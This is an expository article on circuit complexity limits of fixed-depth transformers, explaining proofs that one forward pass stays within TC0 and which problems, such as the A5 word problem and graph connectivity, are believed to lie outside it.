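# What Fixed-Depth Transformers Cannot Compute in One Forward Pass, and What This Means for Goals

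## Forward passes, circuits and complexity classes

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces either the next token or a score for the whole sequence. Transformers are the main component of essentially all large language models in use. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what these networks can compute. A transformer's designers choose its number of layers before training, so one run through those layers, called a forward pass, has the same number of sequential steps whether the input holds ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

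A fixed-depth transformer runs the same number of layers in every forward pass, but some problems seem to need more sequential steps as they grow. Circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the logic circuits that solve them, makes this limit precise. Under mild assumptions about numerical precision, a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in a small class called TC0 in one forward pass. This bound might restrict which goals an agent can evaluate or pursue if it scores outcomes or picks actions in a single pass.

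### The forward pass

A forward pass begins with the network looking up a vector for each token, a list of d numbers that it learned in training, where d is the network's width. The network then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. An input of n tokens gives n vectors.

Each layer then updates all n vectors, first by attention and then by a feedforward network. Positions exchange information only through attention. Position i multiplies its vector by three learned matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It scores every position j by the dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by the square root of the key's dimension. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Position i receives the average of all the values v_j under these weights. For example, if three positions score 0,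 0 and ln 2, their weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If all scores are equal, the result is a plain average, which makes counting easy. When the value is 1 wherever the token is "1" and 0 elsewhere, the average is the fraction of 1s in the input. Language models add a mask, so that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and they run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel.

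The feedforward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets negative entries to zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds a second constant vector. Both attention and the feedforward network add their result to the existing vector. Real models also rescale the vectors, and Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that how a theorist models this rescaling can drastically change the results. After the last layer, L, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token or into a single score.

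A vector in layer 5 depends only on vectors in layer 4, which depend only on vectors in layer 3. Information can cross any number of positions in one step, but each crossing uses a layer, so no chain of dependent steps within a pass can go through more than L layers. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes the computations in a pass as a graph whose depth is at most proportional to L, whatever the input length t, but whose size can grow with t². The square comes from attention, which scores every position against every other, so doubling the text requires about four times the attention arithmetic but no more layers. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model emits a token and runs a new pass on the lengthened input.

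### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a diagram, without loops, that derives an output bit from input bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, take as their first example XOR, the function that is 1 when two bits differ. One circuit for it is

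(x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2).

On the input 1, 0, the OR gate gives 1, the inner AND gives 0, the NOT turns that into 1, and the final AND outputs 1. On 1, 1, the inner AND gives 1, the NOT gives 0, and the output is 0. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, here four (some authors also count the inputs). Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, here three, through the inner AND, the NOT and the final AND.

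The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd number of 1s, and XOR computes it for two bits. Seven XOR circuits can compute the parity of eight bits. In a chain, each circuit after the first takes the previous answer and one new bit. In a tree, four circuits combine the bits in pairs, two combine those results, and one produces the answer. Both designs use 28 gates, but the chain has depth 21 and the tree has depth 9.

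Majority gates do better. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) puts it, such a gate lets a circuit count within a single layer. On three bits, an OR gate reports whether there is at least one 1, a majority gate whether there are at least two, and an AND gate whether there are three. The count is odd when it is three, or when it is at least one and not at least two:

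AND(x1, x2, x3) OR (OR(x1, x2, x3) AND NOT MAJ(x1, x2, x3)).

Adding inputs fixed at 0 or 1 turns a majority gate into a test for any other count. With three added 1s, a majority gate on eight bits tests whether at least three of the eight are 1. The same recipe therefore works for any n, with one counting gate for each possible number of 1s, and the circuit's depth stays at four.

| Circuit for the parity of n bits | Gates, n = 8 | Depth, n = 8 | Gates, n = 1,000,000 | Depth, n = 1,000,000 |
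|---|---|---|---|---|
| XORs in a chain | 28 | 21 | 3,999,996 | 2,999,997 |
| XORs in a tree | 28 | 9 | 3,999,996 | 60 |
| Majority gates | 17 | 4 | 2,000,001 | 4 |

A circuit's depth measures its sequential steps because each gate has to wait only for its inputs. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) states that with one processor per gate, a circuit of depth d finishes in time proportional to d. The circuit's size then gives the number of processors, or the total amount of work.

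The obvious way to solve a problem can be much deeper than necessary. Schoolchildren add two n-digit numbers from right to left, carrying as they go, which takes n steps. Arora and Barak describe a parallel method, carry lookahead, that needs about n processors and time proportional to log n. Proving that a problem needs a deep circuit requires ruling out every shallow circuit, including non-obvious ones, so such proofs are rare.

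A limit on depth also rules out little without a limit on size. Any function on n bits has a shallow circuit that stores the answer for each of the 2^n possible inputs, but at n = 100 that is more than 10^30 answers. Complexity theorists therefore require the size to be polynomial in n, which means at most n raised to some fixed power.

### The ladder of classes

The following classes appear throughout the theory of transformers. Their definitions follow the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023). A Turing machine is the standard idealised computer, which works step by step on an unlimited tape.

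| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size; AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Do the brackets balance, if nesting never exceeds a fixed depth? |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates added | Parity, sorting, integer multiplication and division |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to log n; gates take at most two inputs | Is a Boolean formula without variables true? |
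| L | A Turing machine with working memory proportional to log n | Is an undirected graph connected? |
| NL | The same machine, allowed to guess | Does a directed graph have a path from one given point to another? |
| P | A Turing machine with running time polynomial in n | Can a given context-free grammar produce a given string? |

Each class contains the one above it. TC0 lies inside NC1 because a tree of two-input gates can count n bits in depth proportional to log n, and so can replace a majority gate. A constant number of these trees stacked on each other still has logarithmic depth. NC1 lies inside L because a machine can evaluate a circuit of logarithmic depth one branch at a time, storing only its current position. NL lies inside P because a machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations, so a polynomial-time search can explore them all.

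TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, and parity is a function that separates them. Circuits with majority gates can compute parity at depth four. Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984), in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, proved that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomially many gates to compute it, and they obtained similar results for majority. Their method fixes most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0 and become constant, and an OR gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 1 and become constant too. After a few rounds, too little of a shallow, polynomial-size circuit is left to compute the parity of the unfixed bits, which still depends on every one of them.

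Nobody has proved a comparable result for classes higher in the hierarchy. Strobl and colleagues say that TC0 is widely believed to differ from NC1, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 equals P is still unknown. If TC0 did equal P, parallel hardware could do every polynomial-time computation in a constant number of rounds, which few theorists expect.

Fixed-depth transformers have been proven to stay within TC0. The claim that they therefore fail on a particular problem in NC1 or P, such as multiplying a long list of elements of certain groups, also depends on the unproven conjecture that these classes contain problems outside TC0.

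### Uniformity

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so handling strings of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length N. Such a family can recognise a language that no algorithm can decide. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language that contains only strings of 1s, where the string of N ones belongs to the language if the N-th Turing machine, in some fixed numbering, eventually halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which machines halt. Yet a correct circuit exists for every N. If the N-th machine halts, the AND of all the inputs is correct, and if it doesn't, a constant 0 is. These circuits have depth at most one, and together they recognise the language because the answer for each N is built into the choice of circuit.

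Uniformity closes the loophole by requiring one simple procedure that, given n, builds the circuit for length n. Arora and Barak use a procedure that runs in logarithmic memory, and they show that uniform circuits of polynomial size then solve exactly the problems in P. Much of the work on transformers uses a stricter condition, which requires a machine to check facts about individual gates and wires in logarithmic time. Placing transformers inside uniform TC0 is therefore a stronger result than placing them inside TC0 without a uniformity condition.

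Transformers raise the same issue. A trained language model uses the same weights for every input length, which Svete and colleagues call full uniformity. But some theorems let the width grow with n, so each length has a different network. These theorems also need a simple procedure for building the networks, because otherwise the weights could encode answers to the halting problem.

### What an asymptotic bound says about a finite model

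All these classes describe what happens as n grows without limit, but real models accept inputs only up to a maximum length, which Strobl and colleagues give as 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo. With a maximum length, there are finitely many possible inputs, and a constant-depth lookup table can cover them all, so every problem restricted to those inputs is in AC0. Membership in TC0 alone therefore doesn't imply that a given model cannot solve a problem on the inputs it accepts. Arora and Barak make a similar point about 3SAT, a logic problem that most theorists consider intractable: a small chip might still exist that solves every instance with up to 100,000 variables.

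If a function lies outside TC0, no fixed number of layers suffices for inputs of every length. A designer who wants correct answers on ever longer inputs must eventually add layers, let the model generate intermediate tokens, or let the model's size grow faster than polynomially. The theorem doesn't establish the length at which this becomes necessary, which might be 50 tokens or 50 billion.

Strobl and colleagues defend the abstraction by pointing to growing context lengths and to an experiment in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The experiment is weak support for the TC0 bound in particular, because parity is in TC0 and their survey lists a hand-built transformer with softmax attention that recognises it. The failure therefore has more to do with learning than with the limits of constant depth.

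Direct counts of depth are more informative about finite models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out, by hand, upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, using gates that combine at most two numbers at a time. For the smallest model, with one billion parameters, the bound is 4,370 + 8·log2 T for an input of T tokens, which comes to 4,490 at the maximum length. The logarithm appears because two-input gates must add up T numbers in a tree. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a similar estimate for standard transformers in general:

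depth ≈ L · (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17),

where S is the input length and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At a width of 4,000, each layer contributes 65 steps for a single token and 95 steps for a billion tokens. An input a billion times longer thus buys less than one and a half times the sequential computation. Layers matter far more: across open-weight models Sheffield and colleagues found that depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years, and that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

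## The proof that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a constant-depth circuit can reproduce every operation in a forward pass, even multiplications, exponentials and averages over thousands of positions. Their circuits consist of threshold gates, which are majority gates adjusted to test for any chosen count.

The proof assumes log precision, which means that each vector in the transformer takes up at most c·log2 n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. With c = 2, that is 20 bits for an input of 1,024 tokens and 40 bits for a million. A vector of this size can hold the positions of a few other tokens, but is far too small to hold the whole input. Real models use a constant number of bits, such as 16 or 32 per number, which is stricter than log precision once n is large enough. Strobl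 and colleagues explain that theorists let the precision grow with n because the weights in a plain average over n positions would otherwise round to zero for large n.

### Local steps as lookup tables

Most operations in a forward pass are local, in that they turn a few vectors into one new vector or number. Examples are the attention score of one pair of positions and the feedforward network at one position. Under log precision, a lookup table can replace each of them. Merrill and Sabharwal extended a lemma from earlier work to show that any function from c·log2 n bits to m bits has a circuit of depth 3 with at most

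n^c + c·log2 n + m

gates. NOT gates supply the negation of each input bit. Then comes one AND gate for every possible input, which outputs 1 on that input only. Finally, each output bit has an OR gate that collects the inputs on which that bit should be 1. A string of c·log2 n bits has 2^(c·log2 n) = n^c possible values, so the number of gates is polynomial. For n = 1,024 and c = 2 the circuit has about a million AND gates.

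The table works for any function, so the proof doesn't depend on the formula for the attention scores, the shape of the feedforward network or the way the model rescales its vectors. But using a table makes the circuit very large. A model with a width of 4,000 and 16-bit numbers stores 64,000 bits per position, so c is about 3,800 when n = 128,000. The circuit's size is formally polynomial, but nobody could build it. A circuit that did the arithmetic number by number would be far smaller and somewhat deeper.

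### Adding n numbers

Attention also contains an operation that is not local. With h_j for the vector at position j and s for the exponentiated score, the output at position i is

a_i = Σ_j (s(h_i, h_j) / Z_i) · h_j, where Z_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j).

Both sums run over all n positions. Their inputs together have about n·log n bits, and a lookup table for that many bits would be exponentially large. The proof therefore needs threshold gates here.

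Complexity theorists already knew that TC0 circuits can add n integers of n bits each. One way to start is to write the numbers under each other in binary and use threshold gates to count the 1s in every column at once. For 1,000 numbers, each count is at most 1,000 and fits in ten bits. Placing the bits of each count in their proper columns gives ten numbers with the same total, which known constant-depth circuits can add.

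Transformers add floating-point numbers, which have the form m·2^e. Merrill and Sabharwal give half of the p bits to m and half to the exponent e. They multiply every number by the same large power of 2 to make it an integer, add the integers exactly, and reduce the total to p bits. This last step introduces a relative error of at most 2^(2 − p/2). Log precision matters again here because the integers can have up to p/2 + 2·2^(p/2) bits. That is 2,058 bits for n = 1,024 and p = 20, but the length would be exponential in n if p were equal to n.

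### Stacking the layers

The depth of the circuit for one layer is the sum of the depths of its stages. Let D be the depth of the circuit that adds n numbers.

| Stage in one layer | Circuit depth |
|---|---|
| Score every pair of positions | 3 |
| Add up the scores to get Z_i | D |
| Divide each score by Z_i and multiply by h_j | 3 |
| Add up the results over all positions | D |
| Combine the heads with the old vector and apply the feedforward network | 3 |

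The circuit handles all positions and all heads side by side, so they add to its size but not to its depth. Another depth-3 table at the start turns each token and its position into a vector. A transformer with L layers therefore has a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2D)·L.

D is constant because a threshold gate can take any number of inputs, so n doesn't appear in the formula. If D were 10, the circuit for a 32-layer transformer would have depth 931 whether the input had ten tokens or ten million.

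The circuit computes every bit of the final vector, so the bound applies to choosing the next token from a fixed vocabulary or giving a whole text a numerical score, as well as to answering yes or no. It also holds when each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, as in language models.

Little of this argument is specific to transformers. It relies on a constant number of rounds, a small amount of data per position, and an operation such as addition to combine positions. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff, because the parallelism that makes training at massive scale practical also restricts what one pass can compute. They add that the restriction might help learning by narrowing the set of functions a model can fit, though they have no evidence for this.

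### The uniform version

The argument so far shows that a suitable circuit exists for each input length, but not that one procedure can build them all. Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem shows that a Turing machine with working memory proportional to log n can print the circuit for length n, and that this circuit has the same depth as before.

This also requires the local functions to be computable in memory proportional to log n, which holds for ordinary feedforward networks on log-precision numbers. To print a lookup table, the machine counts through all n^c possible inputs, using a counter of only c·log2 n bits. For each input, it computes the function's value and prints the corresponding wires, after which it can reuse the memory. It also pads circuits of the same kind with unused gates until they have equal size, so that it can calculate the index of any output gate instead of storing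 it.

Uniformity lets us compare the result with classes defined by Turing machines. Uniform TC0 lies inside L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, so the problems a log-precision transformer can solve in one pass are no harder than checking whether two points in an undirected graph are connected.

### The same bound in logic

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, strengthened the theorem to use a stricter condition, logarithmic-time uniformity. They turn each component of the transformer into a block of gates and make all the blocks the same size, a power of 2. A machine can then find the number of a gate's block within the time limit by dropping the last few binary digits of the gate's number.

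The stricter class has an exact counterpart in logic, which David Mix Barrington, Neil Immerman and Howard Straubing found in 1990. It is called first-order logic with majority, or FO(M). Its variables stand for positions in the input. A formula can check which token is at a position, compare positions, add and subtract them, and read single bits of a position's number. It can combine such checks with AND, OR and NOT, and it can use three quantifiers:

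- ∃i: the formula that follows is true for at least one position i
- ∀i: it is true for every position
- Mi: it is true for at least half of the positions

For example, the sentence

Mi. a(i) ∧ Mj. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k,l. (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

picks out the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. At least half of the tokens must be a and at least half must be b, so there are equal numbers of each, and no b may come before an a. The string aaaabbbb satisfies all three parts. The string aaabbbbb fails because only three of its eight tokens are a, and baaaabbb fails because it starts with a b.

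The logic translates fairly directly into circuits. Over n positions, ∃ becomes an OR gate with n inputs, ∀ an AND gate and M a threshold gate, and each nested quantifier adds a level. Because a sentence has a fixed length, its circuit has a fixed depth.

For every log-precision transformer with fixed weights, there is thus a single FO(M) sentence that gives the same answer on every input of every length. Integer division is among the hardest problems in this class, so for any such transformer and any input, one can use ordinary first-order logic alone to define two integers from the input such that a particular bit of their quotient is the transformer's answer.

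### How the bound developed

The first results of this kind concerned simplified forms of attention. In unique hard attention, each head copies the vector from the highest-scoring position, taking the leftmost if several tie. Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that transformers with this kind of attention cannot recognise parity. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) proved more generally that they recognise only languages in AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates.

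Their bound holds with no limit on precision, because copying keeps the information at each position small. With H heads, a vector depends on at most H + 1 of the original tokens after one layer, at most (H + 1)² after two, and so on. However complicated its numbers are, the vector can therefore be represented by a list of those tokens and their positions, whose length in bits is proportional to log n. Such transformers can still recognise palindromes. Hao and colleagues built one that does this with two layers and one head. The first layer compares each token with the one at the mirrored position, and the second searches for a mismatch.

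If a head instead averages over all positions that tie for the highest score, it can count. Hao and colleagues cite earlier constructions in which this kind of attention recognises majority and balanced brackets, both outside AC0. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) call it saturated attention in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*. They regard it as the more realistic model because earlier work had found attention close to this pattern in pretrained models such as RoBERTa and T5. They proved that saturated transformers with floating-point numbers stay within non-uniform TC0.

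The result depends on the type of number the transformer uses. Merrill and colleagues showed that a transformer can recognise every language, including undecidable ones, if it calculates with exact fractions and its internal functions can be any functions whose output is not much longer than their input. This is possible because one fraction can store the entire input. For example, each position whose token is 1 can contribute 1 divided by a prime number, with a different prime for each position. The input 1, 0, 1 then gives 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10, and the factors 2 and 5 of the denominator show that the first and third tokens are 1s. An internal function can then look up the answer for the whole input. Floating-point numbers prevent this because their denominators are powers of 2. The common denominator of a sum is then no larger than the largest denominator already present, so the length of each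 vector stays proportional to log n.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* removed the restriction to saturated attention and strengthened the bound to uniform TC0. Both papers by Merrill and Sabharwal still rely on log precision, which left open whether transformers with much higher precision could compute functions outside TC0. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that they cannot, even if the number of bits grows as any polynomial in n.

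Lookup tables are too large at this precision, since a table for n bits has 2^n rows, so Chiang replaces them with arithmetic. TC0 circuits can multiply and divide integers of polynomial length, and can multiply n such integers together. They compute the exponentials in softmax from the first terms of a power series, with the number of terms proportional to the number of bits. Addition is harder than before, because the exponents are now so large that writing every number as an integer would take exponentially many digits. Chiang therefore sorts the numbers into blocks with similar exponents and adds up each block exactly. The gaps between blocks are so wide that the largest block sum determines the rounded total, unless it lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, in which case the sign of the next block's sum determines which way to round.

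For saturated attention without the rescaling of vectors, Chiang's theorem allows exact fractions with no rounding. This is consistent with the result that saturated transformers with exact fractions can recognise every language, because that result allows arbitrary internal functions. Chiang's transformers have ordinary feedforward networks, which can only multiply, add and set negative values to zero, so they cannot look up an arbitrary answer even when a fraction contains the whole input.

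The earlier theorems are ambiguous because computing "with p bits" can mean rounding after each addition or only at the end of a sum, and the choice can change what a transformer computes. Merrill and Sabharwal round at the end. Chiang also proves a result that does not depend on rounding. TC0 circuits can approximate the output of an ideal softmax transformer, defined on real numbers, with an error as small as 2^(−q(n)) for any polynomial q. The ideal transformer therefore recognises only TC0 languages if its output always stays at least that far from the boundary between yes and no. The result does not cover transformers whose decisions depend on smaller differences, but no physical computer could run them as intended.

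| Source | Attention | Numbers | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | One position per head | Any | Non-uniform AC0 |
| Merrill and colleagues | Average over ties | Floating-point, about log n bits per vector | Non-uniform TC0 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* | Any | Log precision | TC0, uniform in logarithmic memory |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* | Softmax | Log precision | TC0, uniform in logarithmic time, equal to FO(M) |
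| Chiang | Average over ties, no rescaling | Exact fractions | TC0, uniform in logarithmic time |
| Chiang | Softmax | Polynomially many bits, or an error of 2^(−q(n)) | TC0, uniform in logarithmic time |

### What happens without each assumption

The containment in TC0 depends on a fixed number of layers, limited precision, a single pass and polynomial size.

If the number of layers L grows with n, the formula 3 + (9 + 2D)·L still gives the circuit's depth, but that depth is no longer constant. With log n layers, it is proportional to log n. Threshold circuits of that depth can solve every problem in NC1, so the theorem no longer rules out any of those problems. Chiang's result for exact fractions also needs fixed depth to limit the length of the numbers. Adding n fractions can multiply that length by about n, so after L layers the numbers can have on the order of n^L times as many bits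 as the initial position vectors, a factor that is polynomial in n only if L is constant.

Of the proof's assumptions, the one about precision can be relaxed the most. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof fails well before precision reaches n bits, but Chiang's works for any number of bits polynomial in n. Beyond that, whether the result holds depends on what else the model is allowed to do. Some early papers concluded that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, but they assumed infinite precision, and some also assumed arbitrarily powerful feedforward networks.

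The restriction to a single pass matters much more in practice. When a model reads back the tokens it has generated, each pass depends on the one before. A circuit for T generated tokens therefore contains T copies of the original circuit in sequence, and its depth grows with T. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their proof does not work in this case. The theorem applies to each token that a language model produces, but not to a long answer as a whole.

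The polynomial limit on size rules out a table of all 2^n answers, which a transformer of exponential width could store in its feedforward network. A transformer whose width grows only polynomially with n still stays within TC0.

### An upper bound only

The theorem shows that everything a log-precision transformer computes in one pass is in TC0, but it does not show that such a transformer can compute everything in TC0. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* leaves that question open. In their paper on logic, Merrill and Sabharwal say they believe that many FO(M) sentences have no equivalent transformer. They conjecture that sentences with quantifiers nested at most two deep are enough to describe any transformer, which would make the true limit much tighter than TC0. Transformers with unique hard attention do fall short of TC0, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that no transformer of that type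 can recognize certain AC0 languages. They also report that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their width may grow polynomially with n.

Merrill and Sabharwal come closest to a converse with a transformer that evaluates a threshold circuit given as part of its input. The input lists the circuit as a string of tokens, followed by the bits to run it on. The transformer uses two layers to evaluate each level of the circuit. In one layer, each token that represents a wire copies the value of the gate the wire comes from. In the other, each gate averages the values on its incoming wires and compares the result with its threshold. A transformer with 2k layers can therefore evaluate any threshold circuit of depth k. But the input must include the circuit, which may be polynomially longer than the data. A transformer that receives only the data would need an equivalent procedure in its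 fixed weights, and the construction does not guarantee that this is possible.

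## Functions believed to lie outside TC0

Complexity theorists use completeness to find candidates for functions outside TC0. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it by a very simple procedure, called a reduction. If constant-depth circuits can compute the reductions, then a TC0 circuit for the complete problem would give TC0 circuits for the whole class. An NC1-complete problem therefore lies outside TC0 exactly when TC0 and NC1 differ.

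| Problem | Complete for | Outside TC0 if |
|---|---|---|
| What is the product of a list of elements of A5 or S5? | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Does an undirected graph connect two given points? | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| Does a directed graph have a path from one given point to another? | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| What does a given circuit output on a given input? | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Can all the rules in a list of Horn clauses hold at once? | P | TC0 ≠ P |

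The assumptions get weaker down the table. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from the larger classes, but TC0 could equal NC1 and still differ from P. The claim about A5 and S5 is therefore the most likely to be wrong, though it concerns by far the simplest problem.

### Following five objects

S5 is the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. A5 is the group of the 60 that take an even number of swaps. The word problem for either group is to compute the combined effect of a list of n rearrangements from that group.

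Objects A to E start in places 1 to 5, and two moves rearrange them. Move P sends the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. Move Q does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. Each move is equivalent to two swaps, so both belong to A5.

| Moves | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, P, Q | ABCDE | CABDE | CAEBD | ECABD | ECDAB |
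| P, P, Q, Q | ABCDE | CABDE | BCADE | BCEAD | BCDEA |

Both lists contain two Ps and two Qs, but they end differently. The last Q moves A out of place 3 in the first list and moves E out of place 3 in the second, so a move's effect on an object depends on the moves before it.

The 60 positions of a clock's minute hand also form a group of 60 elements, but this group is commutative. Each token moves the hand forward by some number of minutes. Moves of 7, 25, 40 and 7 minutes add up to 79, so a hand that starts at 0 ends at 19 in any order. The final position therefore depends only on how often each token occurs. Threshold gates can count all 60 kinds of token at once, and a constant number of further levels turns the counts into a position.

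For A5, the obvious method applies the moves one by one, which takes n steps. A faster method groups the moves, which is allowed as long as their order stays the same. For example, P followed by Q is a single rearrangement that sends places 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to places 2, 4, 1, 5, 3. A circuit can combine all neighbouring pairs at once by looking each pair up in a 60 × 60 table, so each round halves the list, and a list of 1,024 moves takes 10 rounds. This puts the word problem in NC1. Putting it in TC0 would require a method whose number of rounds stays constant as the list grows, and nobody has found one.

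### Order that counting can handle

Many problems in which order matters are still in TC0. Suppose a robot on a grid faces east and receives the tokens F, for one step forward, and L, for a quarter turn to the left. Given the list F, L, F, F, L, F, a circuit can first count the Ls before each F, for every F at the same time. The counts are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the steps go east, north, north and west. The circuit then counts the steps in each direction and places the robot two squares north of where it started. These two rounds of counting are enough for a list of any length.

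Groups that can be broken down into a fixed number of commutative layers like this are called solvable. The formal test uses commutators. The commutator of two moves undoes the first, undoes the second, then does the first and the second again. In a commutative group, this always has no effect. For the robot, the turns in a commutator cancel, leaving at most a shift. Since shifts commute, a commutator of commutators has no effect.

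In A5 the test never terminates, because there is no commutative layer to remove. Undoing P, undoing Q, doing P and then doing Q turns ABCDE into DBACE. This rotates the objects in places 1, 3 and 4, so it is a move of the same kind as P and Q. Moves of this kind generate all of A5, so the commutators of A5 generate the whole group again.

Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, give spatial examples. Shifts in a plane commute, and shifts combined with turns in a plane form a solvable group. Rotations in three dimensions form a non-solvable group, because they include a copy of A5. Computing an object's final orientation after a long list of rotations about different axes is therefore a candidate for a problem outside TC0. Lyu and colleagues also argue that no image encoder of fixed depth can represent three-dimensional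 rotations faithfully, but this does not seem to follow. The encoder receives only the final image, so it has to recognise one orientation, regardless of how many rotations produced it.

### Barrington's theorem

David Mix Barrington proved in 1986 that the word problem of S5 is complete for NC1, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the general version, which covers every finite non-solvable group. The proof uses commutators as AND gates. Take two input bits x and y and the following list of moves:

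1. undo P if x = 1
2. undo Q if y = 1
3. do P if x = 1
4. do Q if y = 1

If x is 0, only the two Q moves remain, and they cancel. If y is 0, the two P moves cancel. If both bits are 1, ABCDE becomes DBACE. So the objects end up out of place exactly when x AND y is true. In a commutative group, the four moves would cancel in every case, so the method would fail.

We can handle larger circuits by replacing "P if x = 1" with a list of moves that rotates three places if an earlier gate outputs 1 and does nothing otherwise. Renumbering the places converts any rotation of three places into any other, so each list can perform the rotation the next gate needs. A NOT gate takes one extra fixed move, and we can build an OR gate from AND and NOT gates. Each AND gate uses four shorter lists, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of at most about 4^d moves. Depth 10 gives roughly a million moves, and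 depth c·log2 n gives n^(2c), which is polynomial in n.

Each move in the list depends on a single input bit, so the translation takes almost no computation. If a TC0 circuit could solve the word problem of A5, every circuit of logarithmic depth would therefore have an equivalent constant-depth threshold circuit. By contrast, *Ceiling of a Task* cites a theorem by Barrington and Denis Thérien that the word problem of every solvable group is in TC0. If TC0 differs from NC1, then constant-depth threshold circuits can solve the word problem of a finite group exactly when the group is solvable.

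A problem can be hard even when its input contains only two symbols. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) describes a machine with five states, numbered 0 to 4, that reads a string of 0s and 1s. On a 0 it moves to the next state, or from state 4 back to state 0. On a 1 it moves from state 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 0, but stays in state 4 if it is there. Deciding whether the string leads the machine back to state 0 is complete for NC1.

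*The Illusion of State* treats such problems as models of state tracking, in which a text lists successive changes to something and the reader must work out its final state. Tracking whether a light is on as people keep flipping its switch is the parity problem, which is in TC0, while tracking the order of five cups as someone keeps rearranging them is the word problem of S5.

### Functions that only look sequential

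Addition, parity and majority can be computed step by step, but they all have shallow circuits too, so a step-by-step method is poor evidence that a function needs many steps. Sorting also has shallow circuits, although familiar methods move items over many rounds. A circuit can compare all pairs of items at once, then count how many items belong before each one. Adding one to that count gives the item's final position.

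Integer multiplication reduces to a long addition. In binary, 13 × 11 is 1101 × 1011. The second number has 1s in its first, second and fourth places from the right, so the product is

1101 + 11010 + 1101000 = 10001111,

which is 143. A single level of AND gates produces all the shifted copies, and TC0 circuits can add n numbers in constant depth. Division held out longer. Only in 2001 did William Hesse show that uniform TC0 circuits can divide, although people had been doing long division for centuries and circuit theorists had studied it for decades.

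Cellular automata show how similar an easy and a hard problem can look. Each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1, and a fixed rule computes its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 90, the next value is the XOR of the two neighbours. This rule has a shortcut. After four steps, a cell's value is the XOR of the starting values four places to its left and right, and for any number of steps, a simple test on binary digits shows which starting values matter. Under Rule 110, the next value is 1 unless the three cells read 111, 100 or 000. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) uses Rule 110 as an example of a system without shortcuts, because it can simulate any computer program. No general method is known for computing a distant row without going through the rows in between.

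### Graphs, circuits and rules

Deciding whether two points in a graph are connected is like the A5 problem in that a logarithmic number of rounds is enough, while a constant number seems too few. The path between the points may pass through every other point, but a circuit doesn't have to follow it one link at a time. Once the circuit has found all pairs of points at most one link apart, a round of gates finds all pairs at most two links apart, and the next rounds reach four, eight and so on. For a million points, 20 rounds are enough. The same method works when the links have directions.

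Problems complete for P appear to need far more depth than TC0 allows. One example is circuit evaluation, where the task is to find a circuit's output from a description of the circuit and its input bits. A transformer with 2k layers can do this for threshold circuits of depth k, but the circuit in the input may be much deeper than the transformer. Circuit evaluation is complete for P because any polynomial-time computation can be written as a circuit with one or a few levels per time step.

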